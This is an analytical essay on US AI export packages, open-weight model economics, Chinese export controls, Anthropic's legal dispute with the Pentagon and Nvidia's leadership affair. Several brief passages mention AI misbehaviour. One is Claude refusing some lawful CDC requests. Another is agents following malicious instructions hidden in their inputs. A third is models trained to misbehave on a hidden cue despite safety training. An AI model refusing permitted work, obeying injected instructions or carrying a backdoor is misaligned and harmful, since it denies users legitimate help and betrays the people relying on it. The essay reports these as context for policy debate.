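Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points on its general index. That was just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. American companies have released newer models since, so the comparison reflects late October.

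Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Opus 5.5. The actual saving may be smaller, because Kimi tends to write at length. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* records 150 million output tokens during testing, compared with 87 million for the median model. That output would cost $1,500 at list prices. If Opus 5.5 had needed only the median amount, its output would cost $1,740, so Kimi would save 14 per cent on output instead of half.

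Amazon entered this market on December 1 with Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with Chinese models and closed American ones. The figures are the percentage of tasks each model completed, except on AutomationBench-AA, which has its own score.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open) | GLM 5.3 (Chinese, open) | Ergo (American, open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (American, closed) | GPT-6 Astra (American, closed) |
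|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (automated work tasks) | 73.3 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 35.7 | 5.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| Amazon's private tasks | 58.6 | 44.3 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

Kimi beats the closed models on the first two tests, which are public, but is far behind them on scientific work and on the private tasks. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not. Amazon kept its private tasks out of Ergo's training data, but they come from Amazon's own businesses, so I would discount Ergo's lead over Kimi on them.

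 The closed models' lead is more credible, since Amazon was advertising Ergo and had little reason to make it look worse than its rivals.

Other comparisons also put the best open models slightly behind. These models reach the scores of leading closed models two to five months later, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's autumn report. On a software test that gave every model the same tools, GLM-5.3 solved 69 per cent of tasks at $3.99 each, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70 per cent at $13.41 each. A delay of a few months hardly matters to a hospital that wants help drafting letters, but it could matter a good deal to a drug research institute, given the results on scientific work.

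Amazon's Ergo gives buyers who like open weights but distrust China a serious American option. It passed fewer of Amazon's private tasks than Opus 5.5 but cost about a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Customers can download it and adapt it with their own data (Millward, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, 2026). But Amazon optimised it for its own chips, so it may be harder to run elsewhere at first, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

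Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines also released open models this autumn. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B has 1.25 million, according to 凤凰网. Both have far fewer than Qwen, but they are new. Lambert and Brand found that two earlier American releases, from OpenAI and Nvidia, were downloaded far more than was typical for models of their size. Developers seem willing to use American open models when good ones are available.

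### What a free model costs to run

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a buyer needs at least 19 chips just to hold the model, and in practice three eight-chip servers.

| Model | Parameters | Compressed size | Hardware needed | Chip rental per year at $2 an hour |
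|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 24 H100s | About $420,000 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 8 H100s, with little memory to spare | About $140,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One good desktop graphics card | None |

These are rough minimums that leave out staff, spare machines and the extra memory needed to serve many people at once. For $420,000, a ministry could instead buy 42 billion tokens of output from Moonshot, ignoring the cost of input. Unless it needs more than that, the ministry would pay more to run Kimi itself than to buy from Moonshot. Some businesses accept the extra cost to keep their data in house, as *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) found with Ergo.

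The largest Chinese models create demand for the hardware that American companies want to export. Most open models run best on Nvidia chips, according to Hugging Face, although Chinese developers increasingly support Chinese chips too. An Indonesian ministry that downloaded Kimi and ordered 24 H100s to run it would be buying from Nvidia instead of OpenAI, and would still need an export licence under the November chip rule. A ministry running a small Qwen model on an office computer would need neither the H100s nor the licence.

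### Beijing's own export controls

China has also begun to pay more attention to where its models go. On October 16, its commerce and science ministries proposed additions to its list of controlled technologies. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). It has a separate provision for technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, apparently to exempt it from the controls.

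Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the formalities for open release and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval, while IT之家 calls it registration. The difference could matter because approval implies that officials could have refused, while registration may be little more than paperwork.

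People outside China were already using both companies' models. The proposed controls would cover the transfer of the technology itself, including its installation on foreign servers, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). In *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, Stan (2026) noted that the CCTV-linked account said companies could carry on with their commercial work "as usual".

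Beijing wants more oversight of access to model weights, which is awkward for buyers who choose open models for independence. It can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, but it could stop a developer from publishing the next one. A ministry might then be left with a model that falls further behind each year. Beijing has good reason not to block releases while Chinese models are gaining users abroad. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, presents them as affordable AI for poorer countries, and a ban would undermine that message.

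### How much Huawei can sell abroad

Huawei comes closest to offering a Chinese equivalent of an American package. Its main problem is probably chip supply. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. Kessler had a reason to give a low figure because he was defending American export controls. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

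Those figures are old, and neither shows how many chips Huawei can spare for foreign buyers. Chinese developers need many themselves, especially now that the November rule restricts what they can rent abroad. Huawei could probably equip a few prominent foreign projects, but it would struggle to supply several countries on the scale of Qatar's deal for up to 300,000 American chips.

Buyers also have to consider the US government's reaction. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules. A few days later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei chips, and her office soon withdrew the statement.

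### Can packages compete with free models?

The case for packages is strongest when a government wants a whole system. A national data centre needs land, power, thousands of chips and a loan to pay for them, and a downloaded model provides none of these. American agencies can help with the loan, and MeriTalk reported in February that the Treasury was starting a World Bank fund to help developing countries adopt AI. Chinese state banks could also lend, as they have for Huawei's telephone networks in many poorer countries, but a loan is little use for chips that Huawei can't deliver.

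Regulated services also need someone to take responsibility. If a hospital's AI system gives a doctor the wrong dose, the health ministry will want a company that has to investigate and fix the problem, and Moonshot has no such obligation to someone who downloaded Kimi for free.

Security is another argument for American models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents based on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. Running a model locally keeps patient records out of China but doesn't make the model less likely to follow such instructions. The evidence is dated, because DeepSeek has released several models since the finding, and the centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes the packages.

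However, most of these advantages come from the hardware and the service contract, so a buyer doesn't need an American model to get them. A Kenyan software company could install Qwen on American servers, test it and sign a support contract with the hospital. The programme bans Chinese models, so no package could include this arrangement. The hospital would have to choose between Washington's help and the model its engineers prefer, and for a small system the help may not be worth much.

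Packages are also badly suited to reaching individual developers. Diplomats can talk to a few ministries, but not to the thousands of programmers who choose models for themselves and usually pick cheap ones they can modify. Their choices may affect official purchases later. By the time a government orders a national system, local universities and software companies may have spent years adapting Qwen to the country's languages, and an American package would have to replace that work.

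Some governments would rather not depend on either the United States or China. They have seen the United States impose a chip licence requirement on five countries with three days' notice, and China is drafting its own controls. Kratsios said in Delhi that the United States was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in", according to MeriTalk, but a package built around a hosted model such as OpenAI's leaves the supplier in control of access. An open model from any country removes that control, but very few countries can avoid importing the chips.

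An American package with an open American model would come closest to meeting this concern. The government could own the data centre and keep a copy of the model, while a company remained responsible for making it work. South Korea has already agreed to something similar outside the programme. In March it announced a data centre partnership with Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open models, according to Hugging Face. Commerce's rules allow American open-weight models, and Amazon already leads a package, though it is unclear whether that package will include Ergo.

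Chip and cloud companies have the most reason to make such an offer. Amazon can give Ergo away and still earn money when customers rent its servers to run it, and Nvidia sells more chips when good models are free. OpenAI and Anthropic would undercut their own business by giving away the weights of their best models.

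## Anthropic's place in the programme and its dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic is a partner in two of the 33 packages on Commerce's list and leads none. Of the five companies in the Wall Street Journal's report, it is the only one whose products the American military has formally excluded. Commerce published the list 52 days after a federal appeals court ruled, on September 25, that the Pentagon could keep Anthropic's Claude models out of its systems.

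As a partner, Anthropic isn't accountable to Commerce for either package. It presumably supplies Claude, its main product, for the model layer. If Claude is a package's main model, Anthropic had to be a member of the consortium. If Claude is one option among several, the lead company could choose whether to include Anthropic. Either way, the International Trade Administration required the lead company to list every member and its role, so Commerce knew it was approving packages that included Anthropic.

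### What Anthropic refused and why the Pentagon objected

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, officially the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon knew about these limits when it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

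In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could do with information about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed.

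The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding what the military may do within the law. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

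This is a serious argument, because elected officials answer to voters for how the military uses force and Anthropic's executives do not. Exceptions also posed a practical problem. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. Even if such calls were rare, people could die while the Pentagon waited for an answer during an attack.

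Michael also feared that Anthropic might act on its disapproval. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, an episode that media reports linked to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the September ruling. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use.

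On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal labels followed on March 3, and a few days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

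### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth applied the supply chain risk label under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company challenged both designations on March 9. The challenges went to different courts because Congress sends disputes under the newer law straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
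|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence authorisation law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk, as the court read it | An adversary may covertly sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to do its job |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocks the label | April 8: leaves the label in force |
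| Main ruling | August 27: label unlawful | September 25: label lawful, by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 is about covert attacks and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The only analysis behind the label was a four-page memo in which Michael said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

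The Pentagon's own conduct made its fear of sabotage by Anthropic harder to believe. Hegseth had considered forcing the company to supply the military. On March 4, the day after the Pentagon applied the label, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations required, including a discussion of less drastic measures. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

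The D.C. Circuit's panel was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it called the legal questions "novel and difficult" but declined to suspend the label. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

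In September Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. He wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no way to switch Claude off remotely. Katsas answered that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever.

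The majority also accepted Hegseth's wish to break completely with Anthropic, since checking every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and expensive. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless because Anthropic had later made its case and Hegseth had rejected it on June 3. On free speech, the majority concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

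Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and becoming a national security threat. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) noted, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

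### How good is the case against Anthropic?

The government has mostly given up the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it or see what the military asks it. The government's lawyers instead argued that Anthropic could tamper with a future version before delivering it.

The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and Lin noted that the government had no evidence that these tests would fail. They might still fail, because a developer can train a model to misbehave only when it meets a particular cue, and later safety training may not remove the behaviour, as Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024. But any AI developer could do this, and the government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than other models whose workings are opaque.

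So the government needs a reason to think Anthropic in particular would commit sabotage. The evidence for that is thin, since the company stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon stop using its products.

The government has a better argument about ordinary training. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some requests, so a future Claude could refuse a lawful military task without anyone intending sabotage. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the military uses a different version, but the incident shows that the problem is real. Under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, such a risk could be enough. It is much harder to fit into § 3252, which is about adversaries. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under that narrower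 definition.

The courts' rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because it suggests Anthropic could have avoided the label by accepting the contract term. But the government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract's terms, which implies that accepting the term would not have been enough. Michael's complaint about the press is direct evidence that public criticism played some part. The timing doesn't settle whether the label was a response to the refusal or the criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both.

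### The position in early December

The § 4713 label remains in force, and the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Lin's ruling against the other label also stands. The government's appeal against her earlier March order had been on hold while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

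On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit's full bench to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, and full-bench rehearings are rare, but a divided panel and a new legal question improve Anthropic's chances.

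Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. The surviving label should cost much less, because that estimate included the effects of Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders.

### Does the exclusion reach foreign sales?

The surviving label prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk reported in April. It doesn't apply to the sale of Claude to a Kenyan hospital as part of an American package, because the hospital isn't working for the Pentagon. It also doesn't stop a military contractor from leading the package, as long as the contractor keeps Claude out of its Pentagon work.

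Hegseth's announcement of February 27 would have been a much bigger obstacle. His order, read literally, would have stopped Amazon and Microsoft from offering any export package with Anthropic, because both have military contracts. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised such a broad ban, and Lin ruled it unlawful. The D.C. Circuit's decision concerned only the 2018 law, so it did not revive the ban.

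Trump's order concerned federal agencies' own use of Anthropic's products, and Lin also blocked agencies from carrying it out. Several Commerce offices had already removed the products in early March. Lin found that Commerce, unlike the Treasury and State departments, had not made a final decision to cut ties. Eight months later, Commerce was promoting packages that included Anthropic.

It is less clear whether the exclusion covers sales to foreign armed forces. The programme's rules mention defence as a possible use for a package, and the Pentagon often buys equipment on behalf of allied governments. If an ally bought a system containing Claude that way, the exclusion might apply because the Pentagon would be the buyer. A direct sale from the company to the ally's defence ministry would probably avoid the exclusion.

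The Pentagon's label therefore does not legally conflict with Commerce's designations in ordinary civilian sales. The § 3252 label would have been more awkward if it had survived, because it treated Anthropic as a potential adversary and Commerce would have had to explain why promoting its product was in the national interest. The 2018 law allows the Pentagon to exclude even a company that means well, and Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

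### Did the Pentagon agree to the export packages?

Commerce made the decision and only had to consult the Pentagon. The International Trade Administration said that other departments would take part in the detailed review "as appropriate to the issues presented", so it is unclear how closely Pentagon officials studied the two packages.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon objected to the packages or agreed to them. Commerce could have designated them without hearing from the Pentagon or over its objections. A strong objection would have given Commerce a good reason to delay the packages or ask the lead companies to drop Anthropic, so the packages' approval in the first batch is weak evidence that the Pentagon did not strongly object.

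The Pentagon, Commerce and Anthropic have not publicly explained how the two decisions fit together. In October the Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation. After the August ruling, Anthropic said it was focused on "working productively with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That statement came before the designations and concerned national security work.

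### A thaw, or departments with different aims?

Anthropic's relations with parts of the government have improved since February. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so the military was not united in avoiding Anthropic.

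But this wasn't a reconciliation with the Pentagon's leadership. Hegseth refused to reconsider the label in June, well after the Mythos talks, and his department kept defending it in court. Anthropic was still asking for a rehearing a month before Commerce published its list. If improved relations explain the export packages, the improvement was with the White House and Commerce.

Commerce could also say that it approved packages without endorsing every partner. That is formally correct, because its national-interest finding applies to the whole proposal, and a company that supplied one minor application might well get little attention. The argument is less convincing for Anthropic, particularly if Claude is the main model in either package, because officials reviewing a package for security risks would almost certainly have noticed a famous AI developer that the president had publicly denounced.

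The evidence best supports the simplest explanation, that Commerce and the Pentagon want different things. Commerce wants foreign customers to choose American AI, and Claude is one of the strongest American products. The Pentagon wants suppliers that accept its terms. The president could impose a single policy on both, but he doesn't seem to have done so, and the courts have blocked his one attempt to make every agency stop using Claude.

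When American diplomats present the packages, a foreign ministry may still ask why it should depend on a company that the US military has excluded. The diplomats can truthfully say that the dispute was about weapons and surveillance, and that a hospital is unlikely to run into limits on either. But the Pentagon's worry about a supplier's control applies more strongly to many foreign buyers than to the Pentagon. The Pentagon's copy of Claude keeps working whatever Anthropic decides, while Anthropic could cut off a model that a ministry uses over the internet.

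## Reactions and the arguments for and against

In the weeks after November 15, members of Congress from both parties criticised the administration over Nvidia, which leads one of the 33 packages and is a partner in ten others. They complained about chip smuggling and the company's chief executive, not the export programme. But their complaints are relevant to one of the main objections to the programme, that a government can't easily police companies it is also trying to help.

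### Nvidia's chief executive leaves and returns

On November 8, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation after reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. Huang resigned on November 12, and Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement.

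Huang had acknowledged a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman whom American officials believed to be a spy, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday, *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (2026). She was an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Washington blacklisted later that month. The espionage is an allegation, and Huang said in his written testimony to the Senate that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

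Trump wanted Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO. On November 16, the day Commerce published its list, a reporter asked whether the company should do so, and Trump answered, "I would not mind that." Nvidia's chairman told investors the next day that the company did not intend to. Administration officials then spent a weekend planning Huang's return and gave the company assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Semafor reported that Trump joined a board meeting by phone to argue for it. The White House confirmed that Trump was "totally involved", Mollman reported in Newsweek's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*.

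The board unanimously reinstated Huang on November 23 but is continuing its investigation. Nvidia said that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had satisfied the directors that he posed no national security risk.

John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, asked what that assurance was based on. Three Republican House committee chairmen said the decision did not settle their questions about the "mass smuggling" of Nvidia products. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision "reckless" and asked which officials had been involved (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill*). At the committee's hearing on December 3, she also asked "why our government let him" put security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before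 the Senate Banking Committee*).

Huang told the senators he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Lutnick makes the final decision on export packages, so senators could also ask him how he chose them. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised their own investigations of him and his department.

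### Was the plan a reward?

The Daily Beast, an American news site, presented the champions plan as a favour to a disgraced company. In *Trump’s Bonkers Plot After Sex-Mad CEO Bombshell Revealed*, Latchem (2026) wrote that Trump was about to give Nvidia "a major government boost" days after Huang quit.

The dates don't support this account of the plan's origin. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a two-week scandal, which would have started around the end of October. Applications for the export programme had closed four months earlier, on June 30, and the programme was more than a year old. Eighteen other companies also lead packages, and Nvidia's competitor AMD leads 11 packages.

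However, the June deadline only shows when Nvidia applied. Commerce could have decided after the scandal broke, and its rules might have justified waiting, since a criminal investigation into export-control violations can count against a package. It is unclear whether any of the federal inquiries into Nvidia's business is criminal. Trump said on November 23 that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but he also told Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Commerce had designated the company's package by then.

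Waiting would have meant holding back every package that included Nvidia, which would have removed a third of the list and penalised companies with no part in the affair. Commerce may have considered all this and decided to go ahead. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, and that is a fairer complaint than the claim of a reward.

### A falling market

AI shares had dropped sharply before the Journal's report. Journal du Net's *L'administration Trump prévoit de désigner des entreprises d'IA comme champions nationaux* (2026) gave these closing prices for Friday, November 13:

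| Investment | Price on November 13 | Earlier high | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| iShares fund of AI companies | $36.47 | $54.46 (June) | 33% |
| VanEck fund of chip companies | $486.75 | $671.83 (past year) | 28% |
| Nvidia | $162.85 | $243.37 (October 6) | 33% |

Nvidia had fallen by about as much as the AI fund, so its own scandal probably explains only part of the loss.

A designation would be a weak way to raise share prices because it brings no orders or money, and Journal du Net itself noted that the practical benefits were unclear. Commerce was also already late with its decisions, though a government that wanted to calm investors might well have welcomed some good news about AI exports.

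The evidence of an economic motive for Huang's reinstatement is much better. Trump had staked the country's growth on AI and "saw little choice but to fight" for the reinstatement, according to PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026), another Associated Press story. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 per cent on the day Huang returned.

Investors' view of the export programme is harder to work out. The Journal's story appeared on a Sunday, Commerce released the list and the new chip rule on Monday, and Nvidia reported quarterly results on Tuesday, so any movement in Nvidia's share price that week could have had several causes.

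### The case against a "Big AI State"

In January 2026, Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of technology, published a broader critique. *The Big AI State* (Chen 2026) argues that the government is coordinating the market, and that people are wrong to see the administration's AI policy as deregulation. According to Chen, the government takes on some of the risk of building data centres and power supplies, opens foreign markets to American AI infrastructure, and buys shares in important suppliers. Together these measures support investments that technology, fossil fuel, property and asset management companies depend on.

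Chen argues in the brief that the government is using "extraordinary power" for goals that will probably be disastrous for workers, communities and the environment, but does not object to industrial policy as such. The brief calls for public tools that would reshape the technology sector and strengthen "industrial democracy", which goes well beyond reversing what Trump has done.

The export programme belongs to the second part of this policy and is probably the cheapest part, because the 2025 order added no funds. It also fits Chen's list of harms rather badly, because a data centre that a consortium builds in Kenya increases demand for electricity and water there, not in an American town. The critique is more persuasive about the combined effect. Once the government has backed the construction, the foreign sales and some of the companies, it has strong reasons to keep AI investment growing,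 even if it turns out to be excessive.

### The case for government backing

Supporters have made their case mainly in speeches, orders and testimony. Huang, who has a commercial interest, gave one of the clearest statements of it when he told the Senate that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

The argument behind this is that early buyers stay with their supplier. A country that builds its first large data centre around one company's chips will train engineers to use them and write software that works best on them, so changing supplier later means redoing much of that work. The seller can expect repeat orders, which help pay for its next generation of chips, while a Chinese supplier that lost the first sale gets fewer orders and has less money for development. Private companies can sell the equipment, but they can't arrange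 a loan from a government bank or answer a minister's questions about American export policy. The public cost is small if a few weeks of an ambassador's time can influence a choice that lasts 20 years.

I find this plausible for countries that have not yet chosen a supplier, but it depends on Washington's help changing the buyer's decision. The case is much weaker for a bank that already rents Microsoft's servers.

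Huang also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. That aim can conflict with exporting when chips are scarce, because a chip that goes to Doha is one that an American university can't have. The two aims are compatible only if production grows quickly or foreign buyers wait longer.

Chen and Huang could both be right. American companies might win the foreign contracts and the United States might gain influence over China, while American workers see little of the money.

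### Does the programme entrench large companies?

If American officials recommend Microsoft or Amazon, a cautious ministry may not look at smaller suppliers. Large companies would then get more business because they were already large.

The usual reply is that the programme is open to any eligible package and that more should follow the first 33. France, by contrast, backed a single computer maker in the 1960s. Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. In a 2015 study of Chinese manufacturers, the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that subsidies and tax breaks raised productivity more when governments directed them to competitive industries or spread them among more companies. Chinese factories between 1998 and 2007 are very different from AI exports, but the finding supports having AMD and Nvidia on the same list.

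Even with open entry, applying is a greater burden for small companies than for large ones. If a proposal takes $500,000 of lawyers' and managers' time, the expense would be negligible for Microsoft but would take a tenth of the annual revenue of a start-up that brings in $5 million, with no guarantee of a sale. Many young companies also couldn't meet the delivery requirements for an anchor member.

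A start-up can avoid most of this by joining someone else's consortium. But it then depends on the lead company to mention its product to buyers, which may not happen often in a consortium of more than 50 members. The on-demand track looks more promising for small companies.

The programme probably favours large companies, though less than the phrase "national champions" implies. Commerce could settle much of the argument by publishing how much of each sale goes to small businesses.

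### Regulating the companies it promotes

The Commerce Department promotes AI exports through the International Trade Administration and restricts chip exports through BIS, and Lutnick is in charge of both. The fear is that a department that wants Nvidia to sell more chips will be slow to investigate where they end up.

Megaspeed is the obvious example. On November 13 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that his department, State and Defense had for months favoured restricting the company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that former Commerce officials have also alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. In January, Lutnick said on a podcast that he had promised Huang "really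 easy access to the president".

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees Commerce, wrote to Lutnick that America can't keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026).

This pattern is what one would expect if promotion were getting in the way of enforcement, but it does not prove that the wish to sell chips caused the delay. The former officials also complained of "chaos" and "micromanaging", so poor management could be the reason. Bessent was also in an open dispute with Lutnick.

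Defenders can point out that Commerce has both promoted and licensed exports for decades, and that other departments review licence applications. The government also tightened its chip controls on the same day it designated the packages. This is good evidence that the administration as a whole can still restrict companies it promotes, but weaker evidence about Commerce, which didn't write the new controls.

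Congress faced a similar conflict in 1974. It abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, largely because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and gave the regulation to a new body. Commerce's two agencies are already more separate than that, but they answer to the same secretary. Moving BIS out of the department would be drastic. A more modest remedy would be to publish BIS's licence approval rates for designated packages and for all other applications, so that Congress could see whether priority in the queue had led to easier approval.

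### When the government has money at stake

Ownership stakes make the conflict worse. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company, mostly as grants. In June 2026 Trump's talk of government equity surprised some AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

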